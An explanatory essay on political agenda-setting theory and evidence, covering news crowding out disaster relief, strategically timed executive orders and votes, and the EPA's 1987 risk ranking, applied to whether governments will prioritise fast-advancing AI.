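# Whether governments will prioritise AI while it advances quickly

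## What government attention is and how it is measured

Government attention is the time, staff, money and political effort that leaders and legislatures spend on a problem. It is limited, so prioritising one problem means taking attention from others. A prime minister who praises artificial intelligence (AI) in one speech but spends the rest of the week on fuel prices is prioritising fuel prices. Political scientists have studied this competition for attention since the early 1970s, mostly in the United States. Their theories and measures help in judging whether governments will prioritise AI while its capabilities rise quickly, or whether wars, prices, elections and cultural disputes will keep taking up their attention instead.

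### Why attention is scarce at the top

Most of what a government does needs no attention from its leaders. Tax offices, food inspectors and air-traffic controllers work on separate problems at the same time, and an agency can handle a surge of work without anyone in the cabinet noticing. *The Politics of Attention* (Jones and Baumgartner, 2005) describes this pattern in the United States, where specialised committees, agencies and interest groups look after each field, and policy within these small groups mostly stays the same or changes in small steps. Major changes have to go through the president, Congress or the courts, which largely handle issues one at a time. Issues must compete for the president's time and for floor time in each legislative chamber.

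In *The influence of conflict on agenda setting in the US Congress*, Lewallen (2024) uses the term "serial shift" for the move from considering many issues at once to considering one, and treats this shift as necessary for any decision. Lewallen adds that an institution that prioritises an issue also prioritises the advocates and conflicts that come with it.

An institution's agenda is the short list of problems it is dealing with at a given time. While one problem stays on the agenda, others can get worse unnoticed. Jones and Baumgartner imagine policymakers who are so absorbed in the fairness of the tax system that they overlook a decaying public health service. When they finally turn to it, they find that it needs major repair, and meanwhile trouble has built up in the management of public lands. Crowding out happens when one problem loses attention to another, often unrelated, problem.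 Because of it, no fixed level of severity guarantees a response, and a warning that would lead to action in a quiet period can be ignored in a busy one.

Issues rarely go unattended for lack of information. Lobbyists, think tanks, agencies and academics send Congress far more than it can use, and the hard part is discarding most of it. Emotion heavily influences what gets kept. Jones and Baumgartner point out that more Americans died on the roads in the month after September 11, 2001 than in the attacks, yet most people would recoil from moving money from homeland security to traffic safety. On this view, one more expert report on AI, however good, would add to the information Congress already struggles to sort.

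### Four theories of how attention moves

The oldest of the four comes from the American economist Anthony Downs, who argued in *Up and Down with Ecology* (1972) that public interest in domestic problems rises and falls in a regular cycle, more because of excitement and boredom than because the problems change. This issue-attention cycle has five stages. First, a bad condition exists, but only some experts and interest groups worry about it. Second, a dramatic run of events alarms the public, which expects a quick solution. Third, people learn how much money a solution would take and what sacrifices it would require from large groups that profit from the status quo. Fourth, interest declines as some people lose heart, some avoid a threatening subject and others get bored, usually while a newer issue is entering its own stage of alarm. Fifth, the problem gets little attention for a long time,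 with occasional revivals of interest.

Downs did not think that every problem goes this way. Those that do typically hurt a minority (usually under 15% of the population, by his estimate), arise from arrangements that benefit a majority or a powerful minority, and do not stay exciting. Rising prices fail the first condition because they affect nearly everyone. Consistent with this, the share of people naming an economic problem in Gallup's *Most Important Problem*, a long-running series of US surveys, has not fallen below 9% since 2001 and has reached 86%.

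The political scientist John Kingdon asked in a 1984 book how some issues get government attention while others wait. He saw three separate streams in politics, which Brookings' *From agenda setting to policy adoption* (2026) describes as problem recognition, the development of proposals, and the political environment, including elections. A policy window is a short period in which a recognised problem, a ready proposal and political will coincide. Cairney and Zahariadis (2016) argue that attention often shifts elsewhere before officials can devise a solution from scratch, so the proposal may have to exist beforehand. Even then, most windows close before anyone uses them.

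A policy window often opens after a focusing event, which is sudden and visible and brings a problem to the notice of the public and officials together. The term comes from Kingdon, who defined it loosely, and Thomas Birkland gave it a stricter definition in 1997. *During Disaster* (DeLeo, Taylor and colleagues, 2021) sets out Birkland's definition. The event is sudden and fairly rare, it causes harm or reveals possible harm, the harm is or could be concentrated in a particular place or community, and policymakers and the public learn of the event at practically the same time. Birkland calls such events *potential* focusing events because nobody can tell beforehand how much attention one will hold. *Focusing Events, Mobilization, and Agenda Setting* (Birkland, 1998) examined natural disasters and industrial accidents and found that most of them change which issues dominate a field, and that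 interest groups then often try to expand the issue or contain it.

Dramatic events vary widely in their effect on policy. The Exxon Valdez oil spill of 1989 broke a long deadlock in Congress and led to the Oil Pollution Act of 1990. School shootings repeatedly draw attention but seldom change the law, in part because opposing groups fill the debate with their own accounts of the problem. Some problems never produce such an event. An epidemic shows up in case counts, which specialists follow well before the public does. AI is similar most of the time, since test results and new releases accumulate and few voters read them.

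Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones studied how policy changes over decades. They found long periods of little change broken by abrupt shifts, a pattern they called punctuated equilibrium, a term from palaeontology. Their explanation starts with limited attention. Leaders who are busy with other issues miss gradual changes, so errors accumulate, and rules such as supermajority votes further delay a response. When leaders do turn to the problem, the correction is large and often goes too far. A change in how people see an issue can trigger this correction. Americans saw nuclear power as progress in the 1950s, but by the 1960s they had come to associate it with environmental danger, unsafe workplaces and the spread of weapons.

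The theories disagree about what remains once interest fades. Downs expected the problem to stay largely unsolved, though he allowed that agencies and programmes founded at the peak almost always survive and often do some good. The other theories attach more importance to the short burst of attention, because a law passed during a period of alarm can shape a field for decades. A steep fall in public interest in AI would therefore be weak evidence by itself. The laws governments had passed, and the money and staff they had committed, before the fall would matter more.

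AI's rapid progress makes policy proposals harder to time. In 2026 developers were replacing frontier models, the most capable at a given time, within months, whereas a US Congress sits for two years. A proposal drafted for one generation of models may not reach its policy window until people are using the next.

### Five levels of attention

"Government attention to AI" can refer to very different amounts of effort, and it helps to separate five levels.

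1. **Mention:** a leader or an official document refers to the problem.
2. **Place on the agenda:** an institution spends scarce time on it, for example in hearings or cabinet meetings.
3. **Decision:** someone with authority adopts a law, an order or a budget, or openly declines to.
4. **Implementation:** agencies hire people, write the detailed rules and enforce them.
5. **Upkeep:** the rules keep their money and staff, and stay up to date, after the news has moved on.

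Counting mentions of AI can badly exaggerate how much attention it gets. In *Setting the AI Agenda*, Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues (2024) searched the opinion pages of Swedish newspapers from 2000 to October 2023 and found 318 articles that mentioned AI. Only 74 were really about it, so a simple count would have overstated the debate more than fourfold. The others mentioned AI in passing, as one did in a list of research fields that matter for Sweden's defence. Academics wrote 31 of the 74 and politicians 14. The study measures public debate more than government work, since a politician who writes no articles may still be working on AI in committee.

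Getting a decision on an issue is harder than getting it onto the agenda. Jones and Baumgartner observe that advocates in Washington can win a hearing fairly easily but may find it extraordinarily difficult to win satisfactory action. Even when government does act, the decision can change little. DeLeo and colleagues note that many laws passed after disasters just send more money to existing programmes, without a close look at whether those programmes worked.

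Downs's example of upkeep was the Office of Economic Opportunity, which the US government set up in the 1960s for its "War on Poverty". By 1972 poverty had faded as a public issue, but the office was still running. It had some successful programmes but far less money than it would have needed to reduce poverty decisively. AI rules face an extra difficulty because a rule written for one year's technology can become outdated even while officials enforce it to the letter.

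### What surveys record and miss

Salience is how much an issue is on people's minds, as distinct from what they think about it. Pollsters measure it in two main ways. The first is an open question about the most important problem, which George Gallup developed in the 1930s. People answer in their own words, so it records only what comes to mind first. The second is a prompted importance rating, in which pollsters name an issue and ask how much it matters. This gives much higher figures.

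Open questions and lists of issues can produce very different figures, as an invented example shows. A pollster interviews 1,000 adults and asks the open question first. In response, 300 people name prices or jobs, 280 the government itself, 100 immigration, 290 other issues, and 30 AI (3%). Ten minutes later, the pollster reads out a list of issues and asks how important each one is. This time 540 of the same people (54%), including the original 30, call AI "very important". Nobody has changed their mind, but 510 people who consider AI very important thought of something else first. Both figures are accurate, but a campaigner for AI regulation will quote the 54% and an opponent the 3%.

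Real surveys show gaps of this kind. KFF's *What Issues Are Most Important To Voters in This Election?* (2012) put the two questions to separate groups of US voters in the same poll. Three per cent of one group volunteered Medicare, the public health insurance for older Americans, as the most important issue for their vote, while 36% of the other group rated it "extremely important". Part of that gap arose only because many people in the first group gave the broader answer "health care". A gap also appeared in April 2026, when 3% named healthcare in a Gallup survey, while 73% called its affordability a very big problem in Pew Research Center's *Money in politics, health care affordability rank as top national problems* (2026).

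A prompted rating lets people call every issue on the list very important, whereas a government has to choose among them. Listing an issue also raises its score. In an experiment that Pew Research Center's *Writing Survey Questions* describes, 58% of respondents picked the economy as the issue that mattered most to their vote in 2008 when they heard it among the options, while 35% named it when the question was open-ended. More people will also mention a topic in response to an open question if earlier questions were about that topic. A poll that opens with ten questions on AI is therefore a poor guide to how many people were thinking about AI beforehand.

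Wlezien (2003), in *On the Salience of Political Issues*, argues that the open question mixes up how important an issue is to people and how badly they think things are going. In his model, each person scores every issue on both and names the one with the largest product. A voter who scores AI 5 for importance and 5 for how badly things are going (25), and prices 6 and 5 (30), names prices, so the result doesn't record their concern about AI. An issue can therefore drop out of the answers because another problem got worse. For example, in Gallup's series, the share naming an economic problem fell from 39% in early September 2001 to 20% in October, after the attacks, although the country was in recession throughout. Jennings and Wlezien (2011), in *Distinguishing between most important problems and issues?*, asked for the most important "issue" instead of "problem", got very similar answers,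 and concluded that a good measure of importance was still missing.

The usual wording also asks about this country today, so it is poorly suited to slow or future dangers. In *Measuring Americans' Issue Priorities*, Yeager, Larson and colleagues (2011) randomly assigned about 900 US adults to four versions of the question in September 2009. With the standard version, 1% named global warming or the environment. The figure rose to 7% when the question asked about the most important problem facing the world today, and to 14% when it asked about the world in the future. When asked about the most serious problem the world will face "if nothing is done to stop it", 25% named global warming or the environment, more than any other problem, and mentions of the economy fell from 49% to 10%. The standard question probably understates worry about AI in the same way, because much of that worry concerns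 systems that do not exist yet. Gallup's nearest category, the advancement of computers and technology, stayed at 1% or less from March to September 2026. The low figure may still be more realistic for a politician deciding what to do this month.

Some polls fall between the two types. AP-NORC's *2026* (2025) let people name up to five priorities for the government in their own words, and 41% mentioned a health care issue. YouGov asks people to choose the most important issue from a list, but it changed its procedure in June 2025, so results from before and after the change are not directly comparable. Comparisons over time are safe only when the same pollster asks the same question.

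### What official records show and miss

Polls describe the public. To see what a government attends to, researchers count the traces that its work leaves behind.

Speeches are the easiest to count. DeLeo and colleagues tallied entries on infectious diseases from 1995 to 2020 in the *Congressional Record*, the running record of statements on the floor of Congress. But speaking takes little effort, and such a tally mainly measures mentions and misses what officials do in private. Hearings are a better sign that a subject is on the agenda because they take up members' time, although a committee can hold a dozen on a subject without ever writing a bill. For their 1993 study of nuclear power, pesticides and other topics, Baumgartner and Jones examined more than 6,500 congressional hearings and 22,000 media stories, according to Baumgartner, Breunig and Grossman in *The Comparative Agendas Project*.

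Executive orders, a US president's written instructions to federal agencies, record decisions but do not show whether the agencies complied, and a later president can revoke them. Budgets are the closest measure of prioritising in the strict sense, because money spent on one purpose is unavailable for another. However, they lag behind events and miss rules that cost the government little but companies a lot. Staff numbers help in judging whether policies are implemented and maintained, since an office that has lost its staff can usually no longer do its job, but they do not show whether the staff have the skill or authority to act.

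No single data series is enough to measure government attention, so Jones and Baumgartner built a common set of topic categories for hearings, laws, budgets, news coverage and opinion polls from 1945 to the end of the century. This let them check whether a rise in one series was followed by a rise in the others.

### Five questions for each case

Three of the cases that follow come from outside AI, and six trace AI from the release of the chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022 to December 2026. The same five questions apply to all of them:

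1. What drew attention to the problem: an event, a slow indicator, or somebody's campaign?
2. What competed with it at the time?
3. Who acted, and who with the power to act stayed out?
4. What did they decide, and which of the five levels did it reach?
5. How long did the attention last, and what was still in place afterwards?

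## Disaster relief and executive orders: what happens when other news takes over

It is hard to prove that a government neglected one problem because of another. The problems that get attention are usually worse, or matter more to voters, than the ones that don't, so simply comparing them reveals little. Since the 2000s, several economists have avoided this difficulty by looking for days when unrelated news filled American television bulletins and checking whether officials made different decisions around those days. They have applied the method to disaster relief, executive orders, military operations and votes in Congress.

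### Foreign disasters and American television

*News Droughts, News Floods, and U.S. Disaster Relief* (Eisensee and Strömberg, 2007) opens by comparing two storms of similar size in India. The first, in May 1999, killed 278 people and affected 40,000. On the same day, a 15-year-old shot and wounded six classmates at a school near Atlanta, a month after the Columbine school massacre. The American networks covered the shooting at length and ignored the storm, and its victims received no US government relief. The other storm had struck about a year earlier, when there was less other news. The networks reported it, and two days later the US ambassador declared it a disaster, which released American aid.

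Two storms could differ by chance, so Eisensee and Strömberg collected data on 5,212 natural disasters in 143 countries between 1968 and 2002. About 10% appeared on the evening news of the main US networks, and about 19% received relief from the Office of Foreign Disaster Assistance, usually the first US agency on the scene.

The disasters that made the news were 29 percentage points more likely to receive relief. That figure is a poor measure of the effect of news, because a terrible earthquake attracts both reporters and aid, and officials who already plan to help may alert the press. The gap shrinks to between 13 and 16 points after adjusting for the numbers killed and affected, and some of the remaining gap may reflect suffering that nobody recorded.

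The economists therefore needed an instrument, the statistical term for something that changes whether a disaster makes the news but has no other bearing on whether it gets relief. They used two:

- **The Olympic Games.** The networks broadcast an average of 3.6 stories a day about the Games while they were on, and an earthquake is no milder for happening at the same time. Eighteen Games took place in the period, and 448 disasters fell close enough to compete with them for airtime.
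- **News pressure.** This is the number of minutes that a typical network newscast gives to its first three segments. Most bulletins lasted half an hour, so long top stories left less room for anything else. On October 3, 1995, when a jury acquitted the former football star O.J. Simpson of murder, news pressure reached 16 and a half minutes, the highest value of that year. For each disaster the economists averaged news pressure over the following 40 days.

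Storms, floods and news all vary by season, so the analysis controlled for the month and year, as well as the country and type of disaster. With these controls, deadlier disasters were no more or less likely to coincide with the Olympics or busy news, as a fair test requires.

A disaster during the Olympics was about 5 percentage points less likely to make the news and 6 points less likely to receive relief than one at another time. An extra 2.4 minutes of news pressure cut the chance of coverage by 4 points and the chance of relief by 3. These changes are sizeable because only one disaster in ten makes the news and one in five gets relief.

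Eisensee and Strömberg also expressed the effect in deaths. In their model, the chance of relief rises by 0.0442 for each unit of the natural logarithm of the number killed, and falls by 0.0078 for each minute of news pressure. The quietest period in the data had a news pressure of 4.42 minutes and the busiest 14.19. The number of deaths needed to make up for the difference follows from this:

ratio of deaths = exp(0.0078 × (14.19 − 4.42) ÷ 0.0442) ≈ 5.6

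A flood that kills 100 people in the quietest news period therefore has the same chance of American relief as one that kills 560 in the busiest. For the Olympics, the ratio is about three. These ratios make the changes in probability seem larger than they are. Relief depends only loosely on the death toll. Ten times as many deaths raise the chance of relief by about ten percentage points, so it takes many more deaths to offset a difference of eight points.

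The effect of news coverage on relief depends on the disaster. On average, coverage raises the chance of relief by at most 16 percentage points. Some disasters, such as the 2004 Indian Ocean earthquake, were certain to bring relief with or without television coverage. The effect is far larger, around 70 points, among disasters that make the news only when little else is happening. That estimate has a standard error of 25 points, so the true effect could be much smaller, but it is very unlikely to be zero. Of the disasters that made the news, 85% did so on only one day.

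Eisensee and Strömberg could not establish why an ambassador would respond to American television. Viewers may press their representatives to help, politicians may want the good publicity, or officials may treat coverage as a sign that Americans care. Big news might instead reduce relief by distracting the officials themselves. To test this, they dropped the busiest third of news periods in each year, and separately the four most politically charged Olympics. The estimates changed little, although some became too imprecise to be statistically significant. It is more likely that reporters covered other stories, and officials who faced no questions did not grant relief in borderline cases.

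### Which disasters the press passes over

The type of disaster also affects whether it makes the news, whatever else is happening that week. In Eisensee and Strömberg's data, the US networks covered around 30% of earthquakes and volcanic eruptions but less than 5% of epidemics, droughts and food shortages. They estimate that a food shortage has to kill almost 39,000 times as many people as a volcanic eruption to have the same chance of coverage.

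More recent data from many countries show a similar bias. Fetzer and Garg (2025), in *Social and Genetic Ties Drive Skewed Cross-Border Media Coverage of Disasters*, tracked 466 news sources in 123 countries across 3,769 disasters from 2016 onwards. In the three days after a disaster, foreign media mentions of the affected country rose by 7.4% for earthquakes, 2.9% for industrial and transport accidents, 2.1% for wildfires and 1.3% for storms. Floods, droughts and extreme temperatures produced no reliable increase.

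Coverage also climbed noticeably once a disaster had killed more than about 20 people, but editors do not weigh all deaths equally. In Fetzer and Garg's model, a storm that kills 100 people in Bangladesh gets about as much extra coverage in Germany as one that kills 43 in Italy. In India, 45 deaths in Bangladesh get as much extra coverage as 100 in Italy. The strength of social ties between two countries explains part of this difference. The type of disaster, its duration and its death toll explain about 12% of the variation in coverage, and adding ties between countries raises the total to only 19%.

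Disasters can get relief without much news coverage. Droughts got little television coverage in Eisensee and Strömberg's data, but they received American relief more often than earthquakes did (30% against 21%). The average drought affected 5.7 million people, compared with 173,000 for the average earthquake, and aid officials evidently took this into account. AI progress, like a drought, is mostly gradual, and the record on droughts suggests that specialists with a budget and a mandate can act on AI even when it gets little television coverage.

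### Presidents who sign on the eve of busy days

The officials who handled disaster relief did less when other news dominated. Other politicians have deliberately timed unpopular decisions for busy news days. Tony Blair's government in Britain kept a diary of coming political, cultural and sporting events, known as the Grid, to help time its announcements. On September 11, 2001, one of its advisers, Jo Moore, wrote that it was "a very good day to get out anything we want to bury". In 2018 the Russian government announced a higher retirement age on the opening day of the football World Cup, which Russia was hosting.

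Anecdotes like these are easy to collect, since something is always in the news. Djourelova and Durante (2019), in *Media Attention and Strategic Timing in Politics*, tested whether US presidents signed more executive orders just before busy news days, using all 1,647 orders signed between 1979 and 2016. Executive orders suit this test because a president chooses the date alone and needs no vote in Congress. The economists measured each day's news pressure as Eisensee and Strömberg had, but removed any story about an order or its subject. Otherwise an order on stem-cell research that led the news would itself have made the day look busy. They also allowed for the day of the week, the month, the year and the time since the president took office.

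Presidents were more likely to sign executive orders the day before other stories dominated the news, but only under divided government, when the opposing party controlled at least one chamber of Congress. In those periods, they signed at least one order on about 10% of days. The chance of signing one rose by 2.3 percentage points, or 23% in relative terms, when the next day's top three news stories ran five minutes longer.

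The reason is probably that an executive order lets a president go around Congress, and a hostile Congress will criticise that on television. Djourelova and Durante found that news about executive orders was associated with a 0.7-point rise in disapproval of the president under divided government and no change otherwise. A president with a friendly Congress may even want the publicity. The focus on the next day fits this explanation, because same-day reports tend to show the signing ceremony and the White House's statements, while the following day's reports more often feature responses from Congress and are more critical overall.

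Several further checks support the idea that presidents plan the timing:

- The pattern is clear for orders on subjects where the president and Congress had recently disagreed. It is absent for routine orders on government operations, for emergency orders, and for orders that the press had already reported.
- Presidents showed no such timing in their first 100 days, when they often sign orders that carry out campaign promises and have little reason to hide them.
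- Signings coincided with news that a White House could see coming, such as campaign events and sport. They did not coincide with earthquakes, terrorist attacks or mass shootings, although these also fill the news.

The study doesn't settle whether presidents only wait for distractions or also create them. Some of the predictable news concerned the president's own activities, and signings clustered before that news as well. The study also shows when presidents sign orders, but not whether distractions change what they sign, since a president who waits for a busy day may have signed the same order anyway. The stakes are usually low, because few executive orders reach the evening news.

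Divided government returns to Washington in January 2027. If the old pattern holds, a contested order on AI will be somewhat more likely to appear just before a big news day. Light press coverage of AI in a given week would then be a poor guide to what the White House was doing about it.

### Military operations

Durante and Zhuravskaya (2015) had found similar timing in an armed conflict. *Attack When the World Is Not Watching?* compared daily records of Israeli military operations in the West Bank and Gaza, and of Palestinian attacks on Israel, with US television news from 2000 to 2011. Israeli attacks were more likely on the day before other events dominated the American news. Zhuravskaya (2017) puts the result more simply in *Independent Media and Contemporary Military Doctrines*, reporting that Israel carried out attacks on 53.2% of the days before major US political and sporting events,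 such as elections and presidential inaugurations, and on 38.7% of other days.

As with executive orders, the details suggest that the timing was planned. The link held for operations with heavy weapons, which carry a greater risk of killing civilians, but not for those with light weapons. It also didn't hold for targeted killings, which the Israeli army considers too urgent to postpone. Natural disasters, which fill the news without warning, had no such effect. Next-day reports of an attack were much more likely than same-day reports to include interviews with victims' relatives and footage of funerals, so the army had most to gain from keeping next-day coverage short.

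Durante and Zhuravskaya found no sign that Palestinian armed groups timed their attacks around other news. They point out that the groups had mixed interests, since coverage turned American opinion against them but could also bring recruits and money. The groups were also separate organisations that may have struggled to coordinate.

The conclusion rests on the statistical pattern and on public remarks by senior officers. The study contains no document showing that a commander chose a date because of American television. In 2002 Moshe Ya'alon, who was about to become head of the Israeli army, said that the army scheduled helicopter operations after dark to make them harder to photograph, and that such considerations were second nature.

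### Votes in the House after a disaster

Politicians can also take advantage of a distraction they did not foresee. Kaplan, Spenkuch and Yuan (2018), in *Natural Disasters, Moral Hazard, and Special Interests in Congress*, examined 1,525 bills that reached a final vote in the US House of Representatives between 2005 and 2017. They checked whether each member voted with the interest groups that had given the most to that member's campaign. Representative Patrick McHenry, for example, voted for a bill to loosen consumer protection in car loans after receiving $254,050 from its supporters and $1,000 from its opponents.

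The economists then studied about 200 natural disasters in the United States. When a disaster struck, the evening news cut its political coverage by a little over half a minute on average for about three days. Large disasters had a much bigger effect. When Superstorm Sandy made landfall in October 2012, political coverage fell to about half its normal level, even though a presidential election was little more than a week away.

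During those few days, representatives voted with their donors more often. *Under the cover of disaster* (2025), the American Economic Association's summary of the published version of the study, reports that they sided with donors about 80% of the time in the three days before a disaster and about 86% in the three days from its start. Voting then returned to normal. Members from states that the disaster had not touched changed in the same way, so the shift was probably not a response to the damage itself.

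House leaders do not seem to have moved sensitive votes into these periods. The number of votes did not jump after a disaster, and the bills did not involve more interest groups or more money than usual. Members apparently voted on whatever was already scheduled, but with less fear of scrutiny. The result does not prove that donations buy votes, because interest groups give to politicians who agree with them, and some members may have followed their own convictions while the public was paying less attention. The size of the shift is still surprising, because every vote is public and an opponent can use it at the next election.

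Balles, Matter and Stutzer (2024), in *Special Interest Groups Versus Voters and the Political Economics of Attention*, reached a similar conclusion from 666 House votes between 2005 and 2018. When other events distracted the media, donations were more strongly linked to votes against constituents' preferred position. They too attribute most of the effect to short-term opportunism and little of it to scheduling. According to Kaplan and colleagues, an earlier version of the study used similar methods and nearly the same sources as theirs, so the agreement is weaker confirmation than it may seem.

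These behaviours make it hard to judge government attention from the news. When the press reports little on an issue, officials can do less because nobody is asking, as when an ambassador overlooks a borderline flood. They can also act because fewer people are watching, as when a president signs a disputed order before a big news day or a representative votes with donors after a hurricane. If coverage of AI collapses during a war or an election, the government may be neglecting AI, or it may be making decisions that voters would have opposed and that companies with money to donate prefer.

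### How far the results carry

The decisions in the disaster study directly released only small sums. Until 2002, a disaster declaration allowed an embassy to spend up to $25,000, and larger sums needed a further decision. But a declaration could lead to much more aid. Some American food aid depended on it, and in 2002 other US agencies spent four dollars on disasters for every dollar from the Office of Foreign Disaster Assistance. The ambassador's choice often determined whether a disaster entered the US relief system.

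Competing news had much less effect on relief for severe disasters. Of the disasters whose severity, type and location made coverage almost certain, 80% received relief, compared with 10% of those very unlikely to be covered. Competing news mattered mainly for disasters between these extremes. By analogy, an AI incident that killed many people would probably get a response even during the Olympics, while a near miss might not.

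News coverage also seems to affect routine spending less than emergency spending. For *The Influence of News Coverage on Humanitarian Aid*, Scott, Bunce and Wright (2021) interviewed 30 senior officials at 16 of the largest humanitarian donors, including the United States, Germany, Japan and the European Commission. More than half said sudden, intense coverage in their national media had pushed them to give more emergency aid, sometimes to crises with fairly low needs. The pressure usually came through ministers, who wanted to announce money within a day or two. The same officials said news did not affect their annual budgets, which make up 70% to 90% of a typical donor's humanitarian spending. Some even gave more to "forgotten crises" because the press was ignoring them.

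Officials have reason to play down the influence of the press, and one said that admitting to it on the record would be "career limiting". They may therefore have understated its influence on annual budgets. But they were frank about its influence on emergency aid, which makes the contrast between the two more credible.

The interviews also show that coverage can surge without a sudden event. In 2017 a United Nations campaign about "four famines" grouped together food crises in four countries, only one of which had an actual famine at the time. The crises had all developed gradually, but the campaign produced a burst of news, and several officials said it helped to raise money. Some donors had also learned to protect themselves from such bursts by paying into a shared United Nations emergency fund in advance, so that when a minister demanded action they could answer that their money was already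 being used.

The link between news and aid may have changed over time. According to the Communication Initiative's summary, a conference paper found that from about 1990 media coverage no longer had a statistically significant influence on aid after natural disasters. Eisensee and Strömberg pooled 35 years of data, so their average might not show such a change. But officials whom Scott and colleagues interviewed described strong pressure from the news as late as 2020.

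All the studies of American decisions rely on television bulletins, whose fixed length makes competition between stories easy to measure. *The Political Economy of Attention and Electoral Accountability* (Balles, Matter and Stutzer, 2024), a survey of this research, cites a 2023 poll in which 58% of US adults preferred to get their news on digital devices and 27% preferred television. Websites have no 30-minute limit, but readers' time is limited, so stories still compete. However, a president can no longer assume that a long report on one event will keep news of another from the people who care about it.

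Foreign aid is also unusual because most voters know about distant disasters only from the media. Eisensee and Strömberg suspect that news has less influence on domestic policy, where people can draw on their own experience. People have direct experience of some AI issues, since anyone can use a chatbot or read an electricity bill. But few people outside the companies and a handful of government institutes can see for themselves what the most capable models do in safety tests.

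The largest gap in these studies is that none of them measures what happens when a president or a cabinet is too busy with one crisis to deal with another. A war or a financial panic would most likely crowd out AI in this way. The disaster study tried to rule out the possibility that big events were distracting officials, since that would have distorted its measure of the effect of news. The studies of executive orders and military operations describe leaders who chose their timing carefully.

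## The US environmental agency's 1987 ranking of risks: experts against public concern

News coverage can change what officials do within days. Public concern affects them more slowly, because legislatures turn it into laws and budgets that outlast the news. In 1986 and 1987 the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) asked its own experts which environmental problems were the most dangerous. The agency's priorities matched the experts' answers poorly and were closer to public opinion as measured in polls.

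### Ranking 31 problems

Lee Thomas, who ran the EPA, ordered the ranking, though no disaster had prompted it. He reasoned that with limited money it might be wise to deal with the greatest risks first. About 75 senior managers and experts from across the agency compared 31 problems, ranging from underground storage tanks to global warming. The EPA published the results in February 1987 as *Unfinished Business*.

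Frederick Allen, a member of the task force, explained the method in the agency's magazine, EPA Journal (1987). The group ranked the problems separately for four kinds of harm: cancer, other illnesses, damage to ecosystems, and "welfare" effects such as damage to materials. It did not combine the four rankings into a single list of all 31 problems. Global warming, for example, ranked low for health but high for ecosystems and welfare. Indoor radon, a radioactive gas that seeps into houses from the ground, ranked the opposite way.

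The task force counted only the risk that remained after existing controls. A low rank could therefore mean that a problem had never been very dangerous, or that the agency was already controlling it and would make it worse by cutting the budget for that work. The group did not say what the EPA's priorities should be, because those also depend on the law, costs, technology and what the public wants. It lacked good data on many of the problems and filled the gaps with professional judgment.

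### Where experts and the public disagreed

Allen compared the results with polls the Roper Organization carried out between 1984 and 1986. The comparison is rough because the polls covered fewer problems and worded some differently, but several gaps are too wide for wording to explain.

| Problem | EPA experts | Public (place among 15 problems) |
|---|---|---|
| Hazardous waste | Medium to low | High (1st) |
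| Chemical plant accidents | Medium to low | High (3rd) |
| Outdoor air pollution | High to medium | High (4th) |
| Indoor air pollution | High for health | Low (10th) |
| Chemicals in consumer products | High for health | Low (11th) |
| Global warming | High for ecosystems and welfare | Low (15th) |

Hazardous waste produced the sharpest disagreement. In the Roper polls, 76% of people called chemical waste disposal a "most serious" environmental problem, although only 36% knew of toxic waste problems in their own community and 16% thought there were any close enough to threaten their health. The task force knew how worried people were and rechecked its ranking. It concluded that some sites were very dangerous but that few people lived near them, so the total harm nationally was fairly low.

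Indoor air affects nearly everyone. Bostrom, in *Risk Perceptions*, names indoor radon and workers' exposure to chemicals as the problems the experts ranked highest. Neither had an obvious culprit or produced dramatic pictures. Allen thought this mattered, along with the fact that the public had less information than the task force. People tend to overestimate deaths from dramatic, much-publicised causes and underestimate deaths from familiar causes that kill one person at a time.

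Allen suggested that the public ranked global warming low because its consequences lay far in the future, its causes were many and diffuse, and few people knew much about it. Warnings about future AI systems also concern consequences far in the future, but the causes are few and concentrated, because a handful of well-known companies build the most capable models.

The agency's attention followed the public's ranking more than the experts'. GAO, Congress's auditing arm, noted that hazardous waste sites got extensive public attention and federal resources, while indoor air pollution and pesticides got far less of both.

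### What the agency and Congress did next

Thomas could not freely move the money because a dozen or so separate laws governed the EPA's work, each with its own standards. He told EPA Journal that the budget had to meet those legal duties first. In *Priority-Setting at the Environmental Protection Agency, and Comparative Analysis of Environmental Problems*, Morgenstern (1987) also listed political and public pressure, bureaucratic habits and poor data as obstacles.

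Terry Davies of the Conservation Foundation, an environmental group, described in EPA Journal how the laws had become so rigid. Congress suspected the agency of stalling, so it wrote detailed instructions into each new law. These instructions took little account of how agencies carry out laws, so the EPA seemed to perform worse with each law, and Congress became more suspicious.

Much of what the experts questioned in 1987 therefore came from earlier waves of attention. People had noticed smog or abandoned drums of waste, Congress had passed a law, and the law kept the programme going. Some theories of agenda change expect a short burst of alarm to produce lasting gains like these laws, but the laws also tie up money that newer problems may need.

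William Reilly, who took over the EPA in 1989, asked its Science Advisory Board to review the ranking. A committee of 39 scientists, engineers and managers spent about a year on the review and, with its subcommittees, held 12 public meetings. Its report, *Reducing Risk* (1990), made ten recommendations. The first was that the agency direct its efforts where they could reduce risk the most. Others asked the EPA to give ecosystems as much weight as human health, to prevent pollution instead of cleaning it up, and to use whatever discretion it had over its budget to put the most serious risks first.

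The committee had doubts about the 1987 ranking. Its health experts thought the data too weak to rank health risks accurately. Its ecologists sorted problems into three broad groups. They put climate change, ozone depletion, habitat destruction and the loss of species in the highest-risk group, and oil spills and groundwater pollution in the lowest. *Unfinished Business* had left out the loss of species because its list of problems followed the agency's existing laws and programmes, an approach that cannot reveal new problems an agency is neglecting.

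In *Aiming Before We Shoot* (1990), the speech that launched the report, Reilly called for a national debate about priorities. The agency devoted the March/April 1991 issue of *EPA Journal* to whether it and Congress should rely more on comparisons of risk. The advisory board later started work on an update, which *The role of risk in environmental decision making* describes as an integrated list of risks with cost-effective ways to reduce them.

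Congress changed course much less. In 1990 it amended the Clean Air Act to make the EPA regulate 189 air pollutants, and it ordered an outside review of how the agency estimated cancer risks. The amendments did not contradict the experts, who had ranked toxic air pollutants high for health, but Congress was still prescribing the agency's work item by item. According to LSU Law, people who wanted every environmental rule to pass a cost-benefit test later used the 1987 report as a weapon. The report had not proposed this use.

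Two successive heads of the EPA kept the ranking on the agency's agenda for years. It had far less influence on decisions, because only Congress could change the laws, and Congress was listening to voters.

### What a death count leaves out

The psychologist Paul Slovic has long disputed the conclusion that the public was wrong and Congress was wrong to listen. In his 1999 paper *Trust, emotion, sex, politics, and science*, he accepts that danger is real but argues that risk assessment is inherently subjective, a blend of science and judgment with psychological, social, cultural and political factors. On this view, experts also make value judgments when they decide what to count.

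Suppose that ten people a year die climbing mountains and ten die from drinking well water that a factory has poisoned. The climbers chose the risk, had some control over it and enjoyed the climbing, while the families with the well did not agree to it, could not protect themselves and may have gained nothing from the factory. Many people would want the government to deal with the well first, and better information about the number of deaths would not change their minds.

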